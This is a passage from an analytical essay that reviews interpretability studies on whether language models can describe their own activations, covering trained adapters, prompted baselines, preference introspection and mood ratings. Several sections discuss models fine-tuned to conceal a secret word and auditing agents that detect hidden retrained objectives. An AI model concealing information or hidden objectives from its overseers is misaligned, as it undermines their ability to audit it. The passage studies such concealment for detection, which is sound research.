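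2. The model computes the probability of each token of the label, given the tokens before it.
3. Training adjusts α and b to make those tokens more likely and leaves the model's own weights alone.

This adapter treats every vector the same way, so it can't learn a special rule for a particular topic, such as volcanoes. Apart from random sampling, any difference between the descriptions of two vectors has to come from the vectors. This is an advantage over a fine-tuned verbalizer such as LIT, which has enough capacity to store many facts about people and places.

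Pepper and colleagues also tried bigger adapters. A full-rank adapter computes Wh + b, where W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so it has 16.8 million trainable parameters and can transform each direction differently. It did best on the Wikipedia vectors but badly overfitted the sparse autoencoder features, with a loss of 0.64 on the training features and 1.74 on new ones. Their leading explanation is that the Wikipedia vectors have over 90% of their variance in about 200 dimensions, while the features spread over nearly all 4,096, which lets the matrix memorise them.

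### What the headline results measure

The abstract's 94% for finding the right Wikipedia topic, compared with 1% for untrained patching, comes from the full-rank adapter with six attempts at different scales. Pepper and colleagues count the attempt that ranks the right topic highest, which nobody could pick without already knowing the topic. With one attempt at a fixed scale, the full-rank adapter scored 82.9%. The scalar affine adapter scored 79.4% with six attempts. The adapters had not trained on any of the 4,964 topics tested, so memorised labels can't explain these scores.

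Retrieval barely tests details, so a matching description can include a false claim. On their project page, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) show the output "Chuuk Lagoon, the site of the largest naval battle in history" for one of these topics. Historians usually consider the Battle of Leyte Gulf the largest, though American aircraft did attack a Japanese base at Chuuk in 1944.

The other headline figure is for sparse autoencoder features, where the adapters' descriptions beat the labels they trained on, by 71% to 63%. These are hit rates from generation scoring. The lead holds for the largest model but not everywhere:

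| Model and features | Scalar affine adapter | Label and five paraphrases | Six copies of the label | Untrained patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, Goodfire | 71.4% | 63.4% | 54.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama 8B, Goodfire | 62.8% | 62.2% | 59.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama 8B, Llama Scope | 49.2% | 44.7% | 41.9% | 31.3% |
| Gemma 9B, Gemma Scope | 38.9% | 39.1% | 32.6% | 28.5% |

The values differ by a few points between versions of the paper; another version gives 50% for the six copies on the 70B model. In the version with the table's figures, Pepper and colleagues rescore the best of each method's six candidates on fresh text, so that a lucky first run doesn't inflate the result. Against labels with paraphrases, the adapter clearly leads on two rows and essentially ties on the other two. On detection scoring, the original labels were slightly ahead on the Llama Scope features.

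An adapter can beat its own training data because the labels are noisy guesses, and learning from tens of thousands of them can average out some of the errors, much as a regression line can be more accurate than the points it fits. One Goodfire feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others, and that label scored 2%. The adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", scored 100%. Pepper and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked this case, but they also found 30 features out of 4,541 for which no wording of the official label produced a hit in ten tries and at least one adapter description produced ten.

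### Does the bias vector only teach label style?

Pepper and colleagues also report that "the learned bias vector alone accounts for 85% of improvement". The bias vector is b, and the improvement is a reduction in loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a label. Converting the loss back into a typical probability per token makes it easier to interpret:

| What replaces the placeholder | Loss | Typical probability of a label token |
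|---|---|---|
| h | 4.83 | 0.8% |
| αh | 4.54 | 1.1% |
| αh + b | 1.79 | 17% |
| αh + b plus a small learned correction | 1.62 | 20% |

Adding b lowers the loss by 2.76, which is about 85% of the total improvement of 3.22 from the first row to the last. Since b is the same for every vector, it can't produce a correct description of any particular one, so this percentage doesn't mean that b produces 85% of the correct descriptions.

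Much of this reduction probably comes from label style. Untrained patching tends to produce long dictionary definitions, such as "a small hill or mound of earth" for the feature about event listeners. The labels are short phrases that end with a quotation mark, and those closing tokens count towards the loss. A fixed vector can easily make the model write in this format.

Two experiments show what b contributes. In the first, Pepper and colleagues set h to zero, so only b went into the prompt. The adapter trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", while one trained on Llama Scope features produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics". Both are good labels in the right style, but they don't describe anything because h was zero.

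In the second experiment, they converted all the Goodfire labels to capitals and trained a new adapter. At a low scale, where b dominates, every description was in capitals, but only 12.6% of the generated texts activated the feature. At a scale of 2.1, 80% of descriptions were in capitals and 42.8% of the texts activated the feature. At 5.5, almost no descriptions were in capitals, and the share of texts that activated the feature had fallen to 24.6%. For the event-listener feature, intermediate scales gave "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". A description gets its style mainly from b and its subject mainly from h.

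But style can't explain the retrieval results. An adapter that didn't use h would give the same description every time and match only one of the 49,637 topics. The scalar affine adapter matched 79.4%, even though the only part of its input that varies is αh, which untrained patching also supplies. So b must also make the vector easier for the model to use, perhaps by making the placeholder behave like an ordinary noun phrase. The 85% includes both that benefit and the benefit of learning the format. Training an adapter that always inserts b and doesn't use the vector could separate the two, but the comparison of architectures doesn't include one.

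For autoencoder features, training on other labels gives a rough idea of how much label style matters. A scalar affine adapter trained only on Wikipedia topics, with no feature labels, had hit rates of 41.1% on the Llama Scope features and 49.7% on the Goodfire features. Its gain over untrained patching was about half that of an adapter trained on the matching feature set. The other half could come from label style, or from learning how features differ from topics.

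### Naming Plato without being asked about him

Wikipedia vectors are artificially clean because each one comes from a prompt about a single topic. Pepper and colleagues therefore also tested their adapters on ordinary activations, taken while Llama-3.1-8B answered two-step questions. For example, "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" leads to "Athens" through Plato, the "bridge entity", who appears in neither the question nor the answer. They kept only questions where the model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning and could also name the bridge entity when asked. This left 12% of the original questions, and they sampled 500 of those.

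The scalar affine adapter named the bridge entity for 91.0% of the questions, compared with 56.4% for untrained patching. A question counted as a success if only one of its roughly 6,400 descriptions mentioned the entity, with ten descriptions generated at every layer and token position (32 × 20 × 10). On the questions where both methods succeeded, 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name, compared with 0.38% for untrained patching.

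With 6,400 descriptions, the right answer is even more likely to appear by chance than it was in Patchscopes' 32 attempts. If descriptions of an unrelated activation mention "Plato" once in 10,000 times, the chance of at least one mention in 6,400 is about 47%. The trained adapter may also guess famous names more often, because its bias vector steers the model towards encyclopedia topics. A simple control would be to search for "Plato" in the same number of descriptions of activations from unrelated questions.

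In an example about a book by Pablo Neruda, Pepper and colleagues found layers and positions where all ten of the adapter's descriptions named him. With untrained patching, no more than three in ten ever did. The activation clearly supplied some information pointing to Neruda, so luck doesn't fully explain the adapter's result.

But the activation may have contained only the book's title, and a later layer may have supplied the author, as in the example of France and Paris. The test used only books whose authors the model knew. One could check by using a sentence where the author doesn't matter, such as one about the number of letters in the title. If the adapter still names Neruda just as often, the name is poor evidence of an intermediate step in the model's reasoning.

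The adapter's training also affects what it reports. An adapter trained on Llama Scope features found the bridge entity for only 66.4% of the questions, and often described the current token instead. Many of those features stand for individual tokens, so the adapter had learned to report tokens.

### Telling the model the name

Pepper and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen-2.5 model, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They call their prompted description a "Taboo" baseline, after the party game where players describe a word without saying it.

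1. For the self-explanation, the model reads "Tell me about bananas." The experimenters take an activation from just before the reply, subtract the average over all topics, and pass the result through a full-rank adapter into the prompt about the meaning of [X]. The model then writes a description.
2. For the prompted description, the same model, without any inserted vector, gets the instruction "Describe bananas without using the word 'Banana', any part of it, or obvious synonyms". The prompt also asks it to be specific enough for someone to guess the answer.
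3. The same retrieval test then scores both descriptions. A model called GTE-large compares each of them with all of the roughly 50,000 topics, and the score is recall@100.

The prompted description can't use the topic's name, because otherwise the model could just repeat "bananas" and every model would score close to 100%. A self-explanation has no such restriction, so it can include "bananas" and match the topic's title directly, even if the model knows nothing else about the fruit. The prompted score is therefore not quite a ceiling on what self-explanation could achieve, although Pepper and colleagues treat it as one. On an obscure topic, a small model might produce the name from the vector but fail to describe the topic without using the name.

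The scorer may also favour the adapter's writing style. Each topic's entry in the search index contains its title and the stored descriptions, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The adapters trained on Claude's descriptions of other topics, so they learned to write in the style of the index, while the prompted model had no such training. A fairer comparison would remove the topic's name from both descriptions before scoring and show the prompted model some examples of the expected style.

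### The results from 7B to 72B

| Model | Self-explanation | Prompted description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74.4% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 77.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81.4% | 97.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84.8% | 97.7% |

From the smallest model to the largest, self-explanation gained 10.4 percentage points and the prompted description gained 4.4, so the gap between the two scores fell from 19.0 to 13.0 points. The abstract's claim that "self-interpretation gains outpace capability gains" is based on these results and is true in percentage points. Untrained patching stayed below 2% at every size, so size alone did not enable the models to describe their vectors.

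The trend looks less impressive when measured by the relative drop in missed topics. The share of topics that the prompted descriptions missed fell from 6.6% to 2.3%, a reduction of 66%, while the share that self-explanation missed fell from 25.6% to 15.2%, a reduction of 41%, so by this measure capability improved faster. In percentage points, the gap widened slightly from 7B to 14B and narrowed only above 14B, where the prompted score barely changed.

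A ceiling in the test would explain this plateau more simply than a ceiling in the models' knowledge of the topics, which is Pepper and colleagues' explanation. A 72-billion-parameter model surely knows more about these 50,000 topics than a 14-billion-parameter one, but both know enough about bananas, for example, to get that topic into the top 100. The last 2% may be topics that are hard to distinguish from their neighbours in the index, however well a model describes them.

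They partly address this by repeating the comparison on the 1,559 topics that all four models could describe well enough to rank first. Every model's prompted score on this subset is 100% by construction, so a rise in self-explanation there can't come from learning about topics that the smaller models didn't know. This subset is a better control than the full set, but it covers only the topics that are easiest to describe, and a larger model can still know more about each of them.

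The adapters also grew with the models. *SelfIE Adapters for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a model card, lists about 67.1 million trainable parameters, while the same design has about 12.8 million for the 7B model. The 72B adapter could also learn from activations at 40 layers instead of 14. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a bigger adapter with more training data. A prompted description can't show this because it doesn't use the adapter.

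The 14B and 32B models have adapters of the same size because their vectors have the same length. Averaged over the middle layers, self-explanation still improved from 77.2% for the 14B model to 81.4% for the 32B model. But at each model's best single layer, the share of topics ranked first fell from 39.9% to 32.3%. Adapter size doesn't seem to explain the whole trend, but the trend depends on which layers one chooses.

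### A simple formula for the identification rate

It isn't obvious whether one should subtract the two scores, divide them or compare their gains. A simple model, which doesn't come from Pepper and colleagues, helps to decide. Suppose that a model identifies the concept from the vector with probability r. When it does, it describes the concept as well as if someone had told it the name, and scores k on average. When it doesn't, it scores the guess rate g. The average self-explanation score is then

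s = rk + (1 − r)g,

which gives

r = (s − g) / (k − g).

We can call r the identification rate. Separating out r is the simplest version of the earlier split between finding the topic and writing about it, and only r depends on reading the state.

In a made-up example, self-explanation scores 0.40 for a small model and 0.60 for a large one, and the guess rate is 0.05.

| | Self-explanation, s | Prompted, k | Gap, k − s | Identification rate, r |
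|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, small model | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| First case, large model | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Second case, small model | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Second case, large model | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The improvement in s is the same in both cases, but it comes from different sources. In the first, almost all of the improvement comes from better descriptions of concepts that the small model could already identify. In the second, the large model identifies many more concepts. Someone who looked only at s would conclude that access improved equally.

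The first case also shows that differences can be misleading, since the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.35 even though r rises slightly. With a fixed guess rate and a rising k, r increases whenever the gain in s divided by the gain in k is larger than the current r. Access can therefore improve even when self-explanation improves more slowly than capability.

For the Qwen models, the guess rate is about 100/49,637, or 0.2%, and the identification rates are 0.80, 0.79, 0.83 and 0.87. If the model behind these rates is right, access stayed about the same from 7B to 14B and then improved moderately. This supports a weaker form of the claim by Pepper and colleagues, and seems a fairer summary than the comparison of 10.4 points with 4.4. The sampling error on each self-explanation score is about one point, so the random choice of topics probably doesn't explain the rise. However, each size has only one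 adapter, and another training run might give a somewhat different score.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a model either identifies the concept or learns nothing about it, but a model given v_volcano may identify only the general area, "natural disasters". Suppose it identifies the exact concept 40% of the time and the general area another 40%, and that k = 0.9 and g = 0.05. If a description of the general area scores 0.5, then s = 0.57 and the formula gives r = 0.61. Suppose a larger model identifies both at the same rates but writes richer descriptions of the general area, which score 0.7. Then s rises to 0.65 and r to 0.71, which looks like better access although only the writing has improved.

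This matters for the Qwen results because recall@100 gives credit for near misses. In a separate test of adapters on the 7B model with six attempts, the right topic was among the closest 100 for 95.2% of the vectors but ranked first for only 52.6%. The gap between self-explanation and prompted descriptions also narrows with model size in recall@1, so near misses are a less likely explanation for the whole trend. Reporting r for both would still be worthwhile.

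If the test is so easy that k stays near its ceiling of 1, the formula can't correct for further gains in capability, and r follows s. This is roughly what happens from 14B to 72B. A harder list of topics, with many similar kinds of volcano or composer, would leave room for the prompted score to keep rising.

Chance is a reasonable estimate of g for retrieval from 50,000 topics, but not for generation scoring, where even the bland descriptions at the lowest scale in the capitals experiment had a hit rate of 12.6%. A scorer that rewards fluency also makes chance too low an estimate, since a confident description of the wrong concept will get some credit. If that credit is the same for all descriptions, measuring g with the trained adapter and the wrong vector removes it. But if the credit is larger for the adapter's learned style than for the prompted model's style, as the index of Claude's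 descriptions might cause, r will still be too high.

Some concepts, including many autoencoder features and the words that Hewitt and colleagues taught to Gemma, have no name to put in a prompt. The natural substitute is the feature's official label, but if the grader compares the answer with that same label, the prompted model only has to repeat what it was just told. k will then be close to 1 at every size, so the control won't correct for anything.

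In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's direction into a Gemma model and fine-tune the layers after that point to write the feature's official label. With 12,000 training examples and a layer about a quarter of the way through, a judge found agreement with the label for 19.6% of features at 1 billion parameters, 32.9% at 4 billion and 48.1% at 27 billion. Agreement also depends heavily on the layer. For the 27-billion-parameter model it fell to 24.5% at a late layer, below the 4-billion-parameter model's score at an early one. The increase with size needs a control of this kind because larger models may read the directions better, or they may be better at guessing what a labelling pipeline would write. One could prompt each model with several passages that activate the feature, without the label, to measure how well it guesses such labels from ordinary text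 and how that changes with size.

A wrong label can make r too low or too high, depending on the scorer. Suppose a feature stands for event listeners, but its label is about completing a code snippet. If the grader compares answers with the label, the prompted model will do well and a faithful self-explanation will do badly, so r will be too low. If the grader tests whether text from the description activates the feature, the prompted model will do badly and r will be too high, possibly above 1. On Llama 70B, using the labels' 63.4% as k and the adapter's 71.4% as s gives an identification rate above 1 for any guess rate below 63.4%. No probability can exceed 1, so such a result is a useful sign that the prompt named the feature poorly.

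### What a prompted description cannot show

Even a perfect identification rate would not show how the model identified the concept. The self-explanation for bananas starts from an activation that the model computed after reading "Tell me about bananas." The adapter might only make the word "bananas" recoverable from that activation, and the model would then describe bananas from general knowledge. A text-only baseline would do almost perfectly here, because the input contains the answer. This is a problem for any claim of privileged access, though it hardly matters for checking whether a vector stands for bananas.

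To rule out leaked text, an experiment must keep the text the same while changing the model's state, as *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* does with its three secret-word models. The verbalizer was trained only on activations from the original model, not on the fine-tuned copies or their secret words. An experimenter could add a prompted description by telling the original model each secret word and grading its hints the same way. Keeping the text fixed would test where the information came from, and the prompted score would show how much of the quality came from knowing the word.

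A prompted description also can't show which details came from the vector, since "magma" counts toward both s and k. That is fine for measuring identification, but r then measures the chance of finding the concept, not the share of the description that is faithful. *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, the workshop version of the adapter study by Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, concludes that "faithful self-explanation of learned concepts improves with scale". The evidence for this is decent if "faithful" means that the description names the right topic and changes when the vector does. It doesn't extend to everything else in the description, as the false claim about Chuuk Lagoon shows.

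The control also does not test for second-order monitoring, where a model represents facts about its own state. As with other patching methods, the prompt does not indicate that the state is the model's own. A model could answer correctly for all 49,637 topics by treating each inserted vector as an unfamiliar noun.

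## Can a test be built in which general knowledge is no help?

A prompted description measures how much general knowledge contributes to a good answer. One can also try to remove that contribution by asking about something a well-read outsider couldn't guess, as the shuffled version of PersonaQA does. The input text must not reveal the answer either. Any remaining accuracy should then come from the internal state.

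Keeping the answer out of the text is hard because a model's activations depend only on its input text and its weights. A state can therefore be unguessable only to an observer who has the text and general knowledge but not the weights. An experimenter can create such a state by choosing a property of the activations that is unrelated to the text's meaning, by retraining the model to change its weights, or by adding a vector to the activations, as in concept injection.

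The quantity of interest is then

accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor that sees only the text.

In practice, researchers can only subtract the score of the best text-only predictor they have tried. If that predictor is weak, the difference will look like the model's access to its own internal states.

### Labels made from the model's own activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had models predict labels that came from their own activations, a design that Singh and colleagues call self-report classification. It works as follows:

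1. The model reads a set of sentences, and the experimenter records an activation h for each.
2. The experimenter picks a direction w and computes the projection wᵀh for each sentence.
3. A clustering program sorts the projections into two groups, which become the labels.
4. In a fresh run, the model sees some sentences with their labels and predicts the labels of new sentences.

A model can sometimes predict the labels correctly without reporting on an internal state, even though the labels come from activations. The sentences describe everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a crying baby "I hate you" instead of "I love you". One way to choose w was to train a probe to detect wrongdoing. The label then means little more than "this person did something bad", and a model can work that out from the labelled examples like any other pattern in text.

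Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before training the probe. The probe still yields a direction onto which every sentence can be projected, but the projection no longer tracks wrongdoing. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell close to the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label. Llama-3.1-70B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results.

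The other way to choose w was to use principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. No one assigns these a meaning, but they may still correlate with a sentence's topic or length. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained probes on the tokens' input embeddings, averaged over the sentence, which removes information about word order. With the same number of labelled examples as the model, the probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

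This is strong evidence that the original results don't require privileged access, which is all that Singh and colleagues claim. It is weaker evidence that models lack access. An arbitrary direction among 4,096 dimensions may be impossible to identify from the examples that fit in a prompt, even for a system that can read the activations perfectly. Training a probe on the activations with the same labelled examples would help test this. If the probe also scored near the baseline, the model's failure would only show that the task was too hard to learn from those examples.

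Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to raise or lower the measured value, with some success. The same objection applies, because once a model has worked out that "high" means wrongdoing, it can raise the value by writing about wrongdoing.

### Predicting which belief is stronger

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) chose a state that seems harder to infer from the text. For example, a model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris, but its prompt contains evidence for Rome. Their Belief Dominance measure tracks how strongly the model represents each answer across its layers. They sorted the values for each answer into three clusters and asked the model to predict the cluster from 30 labelled examples.

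Singh and colleagues reanalysed this with probes given only the input embeddings of two names, "France" and "Rome" in one version and "Paris" and "Rome" in the other. Neither pair indicated that the prompt contained a false claim.

| Accuracy on three clusters | Llama 70B, true answer | Llama 70B, false answer | Gemma 27B, true answer | Gemma 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
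| Probe on "France" and "Rome" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Probe on "Paris" and "Rome" | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes detect how common the names are. Models recall facts about famous places more reliably and respond differently when those facts are contradicted, so a place's fame could easily predict which belief is stronger.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. The probes were trained on half of 900 examples, with the three clusters balanced, so they probably had far more examples than the models, which had 30. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the models and the probes have the same information, because all the scores are around one half and a model could be right about different cases from the probe. Training a predictor on the two names together with the model's answer would test this. If it beat a predictor trained on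 the names alone, the model's answer would be adding information.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also argued for introspection on the grounds that injecting a vector for the false answer made the model predict that its belief in that answer was stronger. But if the model computes its prediction from the two names, a vector for "Rome" will disturb that computation too, so the injection would affect the prediction with or without introspection.

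### Reporting random preferences

If the text and the world both hold clues about a model's existing states, an experimenter can give the model new ones. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with preferences. They made up 100 decision-makers with familiar names, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth chooses between flats and Thor between refrigerators. Each choice involves five attributes, and each attribute has a random weight ω_i between −100 and 100. The decision-maker picks the option with the higher total,

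Σ_i ω_i o_i,

where o_i is the option's normalised value on attribute i. For example, Macbeth might have a weight of −80 for ceiling height and 30 for natural light, in which case he would usually prefer a dark flat with low ceilings to a bright one with high ceilings.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training data. They then asked for 50 new choices per decision-maker and used these to estimate the weights the models actually applied. In separate conversations, they told the models to consider a choice and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and averaged the answers over ten such prompts. The models couldn't infer the weights by looking back at their choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports.

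| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and weights the models used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports by the original models and weights the trained models used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the trained models and weights they used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The second row is the control for general knowledge. The original models know what people usually want in a flat, but this barely helped them guess random preferences. The 0.10 for GPT-4o could reflect ordinary tastes that survived the training. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29), which is far from precise but much more than general knowledge can explain. The weights are also estimated from a limited number of choices, which tends to lower the correlation.

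For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to state the weights of 50 decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the groups. The models can't have memorised the answers, because the weights are random and one group's can't be worked out from the other's. They may have become better at consulting what they know about their preferences, or just better at expressing it as a number from −100 to 100.

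The same training also improved reports about preferences that the models already had. In 100 new kinds of choice, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This matters in practice because people mostly want to know about preferences that nobody deliberately installed. But it is weaker evidence of access, since general knowledge helps again. A model can guess the weights using the same common sense about Jean Valjean's tastes that it uses to choose his cereal. An outside model that never saw the choices might also guess the weights, so these figures need a baseline like the one in the second row.

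### Are the reports stored knowledge?

Even the results on random preferences don't show that the models looked at anything internal when they answered, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also have disposed it to say that it prefers them, without any "looking inward". They call their prompts introspection prompts but say they are agnostic about whether the models introspect. Singh and colleagues also object that the model may retrieve a stored fact about itself instead of monitoring the process that produces the choice, just as a person can say that they dislike olives without tasting one. They add that the preference weights are stable traits, so the experiment doesn't test reports about a particular computation.

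The stored fact may not even be about the model. The training examples show what the model would choose as Macbeth, so it could have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings, much as it might learn a fact about a character in a novel. Inferring this from his choices would be impressive, but it would only show that the model knows something about Macbeth.

One test for stored knowledge would be to change the preference without any training. Suppose an experimenter finds a direction that controls how much weight the model gives ceiling height, and adds a vector along it while the model is answering. This should change the model's choices. If the reported weight changes to match, the report depends on the current state, but if it stays the same, the model is repeating a value it learned in training. The experimenter would also need to rule out a vector that simply makes the model say larger numbers,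 for example by checking that the other four reported weights stay the same.

### One text, three secret words

Secret-word models avoid some of these difficulties, because the verbalizer has no training on the secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used twelve of them. Each is one of four open models with an adapter, a small set of weight changes trained to make the model hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying the word. A natural language autoencoder's verbalizer, trained only on the original model, describes the activation at every token of a conversation.

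Across all positions, the descriptions named the secret word 14 to 27% of the time. Part of this could be text inversion, because the conversations include the model's own hints. For example, any reader could guess "moon" from a reply about tides and night skies. The positions before the reply provide stronger evidence. The text there is a fixed template and a request for the secret. It is the same for all three models built on the same original, and it contains none of their secret words.

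If the descriptions came from text inversion, they would be the same for all three models at these positions. Instead, they named the model's own word at 12 to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. General knowledge can't account for the difference either, because the same verbalizer wrote all three descriptions. Only the target model's weights differ, and they can affect the description only through the activations.

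This is this section's clearest demonstration that words can come from a model's internal state, but it is narrow. The verbalizer is a separate trained model, so the secret-word model isn't explaining itself. The test also scores only one word in each description, so any other details may still come from general knowledge.

### How often does the wrong word come up?

The 2.8% figure matters as much as the 25%. A verbalizer that often says "moon" will look successful whenever the secret happens to be "moon". Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran into this problem with 20 secret-word models for each of the same four originals. Their verbalizer received the difference between two activations,

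Δ = h(x; retrained weights) − h(x; original weights),

which should remove whatever the two models have in common, including most of their response to the text. The text x contained neither the secret word nor a request for it.

For most words, the verbalizer named the secret much more often for the model that was hiding it than for the others. But with Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that were hiding something else, and "song" also came up too often. The high score for the "book" model is therefore mostly due to the verbalizer's tendency to produce "book" whatever the secret is.

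The 40% counts a description as naming "book" if any of four samples did. If the samples were independent, a single sample would need only a 12% chance of containing the word, since 1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40. As with Patchscopes' 32 attempts, taking several samples raises the false-mention rate along with the hit rate, so both rates must come from the same number of samples. If M(i, j) is the share of descriptions of model i that mention word j, a fair score for word j is

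M(j, j) − average of M(i, j) over the other models i.

The false-mention rate is a guess rate for one particular word. Averaging over all words would hide the high rates for some of them, because most words are almost never mentioned by mistake.

This control matters more when the verbalizer is trained with a reward for naming the right word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained it further with a bonus for naming the secret words of six models, which could have taught it simply to mention more concrete nouns. On seven other Qwen models, whose secret words were not part of this training, the average rate of naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Mentions of the wrong words mostly stayed below 2%, so most of the improvement is real. But the trained verbalizer also began to mention "snow" wrongly, in up to 12.6% of descriptions for a model with a different secret word. "Snow" was one of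 the seven test words, so the score for that word should be adjusted downward. On Gemma-3-12B, the average rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

A related control deals with word association. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the verbalizer combinations of activations, such as king − man + woman, and checked whether it named the fourth word of the analogy, "queen". It did in 80 to 87% of descriptions when the activations came from the words' own positions. Some of these words would be easy to reach by association, since the activation for "Baghdad" alone may make the verbalizer mention Iraq. They repeated the count using only analogies where the third word alone never produced the answer, and the rate was still 77 to 82%. The combination matters, although the verbalizer may still have used its knowledge of kings and queens to put the answer into words.

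Secret words make good tests partly because they are arbitrary, but the objectives that auditors care about usually aren't. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also studied three Qwen models that others had trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. An agent using the verbalizer's descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5 for identifying what had changed. A baseline agent that saw no activations, but could ask the original and retrained models up to five questions, averaged 1.80. Activation oracles averaged 3.18, but on the medical model they scored 2.00 to the baseline's 1.87, barely better than questioning the models. Shuffling doesn't help here because there is no arbitrary word to swap. The best available option is to give the baseline more questions and see whether the advantage remains.

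### Rating a mood from 0 to 9

Experimenters put preferences and secret words into the model. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) instead studied states that arise on their own during a conversation. They used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and generated 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday topics such as meal planning and sleep, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After each turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

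They compared the ratings with probes. To build the happiness probe, they had the model answer neutral questions under a system prompt that made it happy and another that made it sad, then took the difference between the average activations under the two prompts. The probe score is the average projection of the model's activations onto this difference, measured over its latest reply before the rating question.

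The printed ratings were nearly useless, because the model repeated the same few numbers. Martorell and Bianchi instead used the average rating implied by the model's probabilities,

E = Σ_i i · P(i), for i from 0 to 9.

Suppose the most likely rating is 7, with a probability of 0.6. If 8 has a probability of 0.3 and 6 has a probability of 0.1, the expected rating E is 7.2. If those two probabilities are swapped, E is 6.8. The printed answer is 7 in both cases, but the change is visible in the probabilities.

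These ratings rose and fell with the probe scores. The rank correlation was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing (the happiness scale), 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Random directions gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17. The correlations were already between 0.26 and 0.65 after the first turn, before the ratings and probe scores could have drifted together over the conversation. The lowest of these, for focus, wasn't statistically significant.

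### Would the conversation alone predict the ratings?

None of this rules out that the model bases its rating on the text of its reply. The probe score comes from the tokens of that reply, which the model can see when it gives the rating. A reply full of exclamation marks may well score high on the interest probe, and anyone who read it would also rate it high for interest. The model could be doing the same, just as Gemini could judge its temperature from its own sentence about elephants. The random directions don't address this, because they only show that the probe's direction matters.

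Martorell and Bianchi concede that part of the information may come purely from the conversation. Their main answer is to steer the model while keeping the conversation the same. The happiness rating rose when they added the happiness vector to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. Steering had similar effects for the other three concepts. This is good evidence that the ratings causally depend on the probe's direction, but we can't tell from it how much of the 0.76 or 0.68 comes from the state.

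The steering was also much stronger than the natural variation in the state. By Martorell and Bianchi's formulas, the weakest setting, a strength of 2, adds 0.4 to the wellbeing projection at each of five layers, while the natural scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11. Each unit of strength raised the wellbeing rating by 0.19 on average. If the effect is linear, a typical natural difference in the state would change the rating by only about 0.1. If the ratings vary much more than that between conversations, most of the variation would have to come from something else, such as the text or other features that accompany the probe's direction.

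A text-only baseline would be easy to add. Another model could read each conversation up to the same point and estimate how interested the assistant seems. If t is this estimate, r the model's own rating and p the probe score, the correlation that remains after accounting for the text is

(ρ_rp − ρ_rt ρ_pt) / √((1 − ρ_rt²)(1 − ρ_pt²)).

Suppose the 0.76 for interest is an ordinary correlation between the rating and the probe score. If the outside estimate correlates at 0.80 with both, controlling for it leaves a correlation of 0.33. If it correlates at 0.87 with both, almost no correlation is left. An outside reader would therefore have to be quite good to explain away the result for interest. For focus, a correlation of about 0.63 with each would be enough.

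This baseline matters most for the comparison of model sizes. With Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations reached 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest. To account for these, an outside reader would need to predict both quantities almost perfectly, so what a stranger can read in the text probably doesn't fully explain them. But for focus and impulsivity, the same model's correlations were −0.23 and 0.07. Martorell and Bianchi report that the average share of variance explained rises from 0.12 to 0.37 to 0.61 across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. These averages leave out two cases where steering moved the rating the wrong way, focus on the smallest model and impulsivity on the largest. Including all four concepts changes the averages to about 0.09, 0.37 and 0.46, which removes most of the improvement beyond 3 billion parameters. A larger model may also be better at judging the mood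 of a conversation, including one it took no part in. Asking each model to rate the assistant in another model's conversations would measure that ability directly.

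## Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

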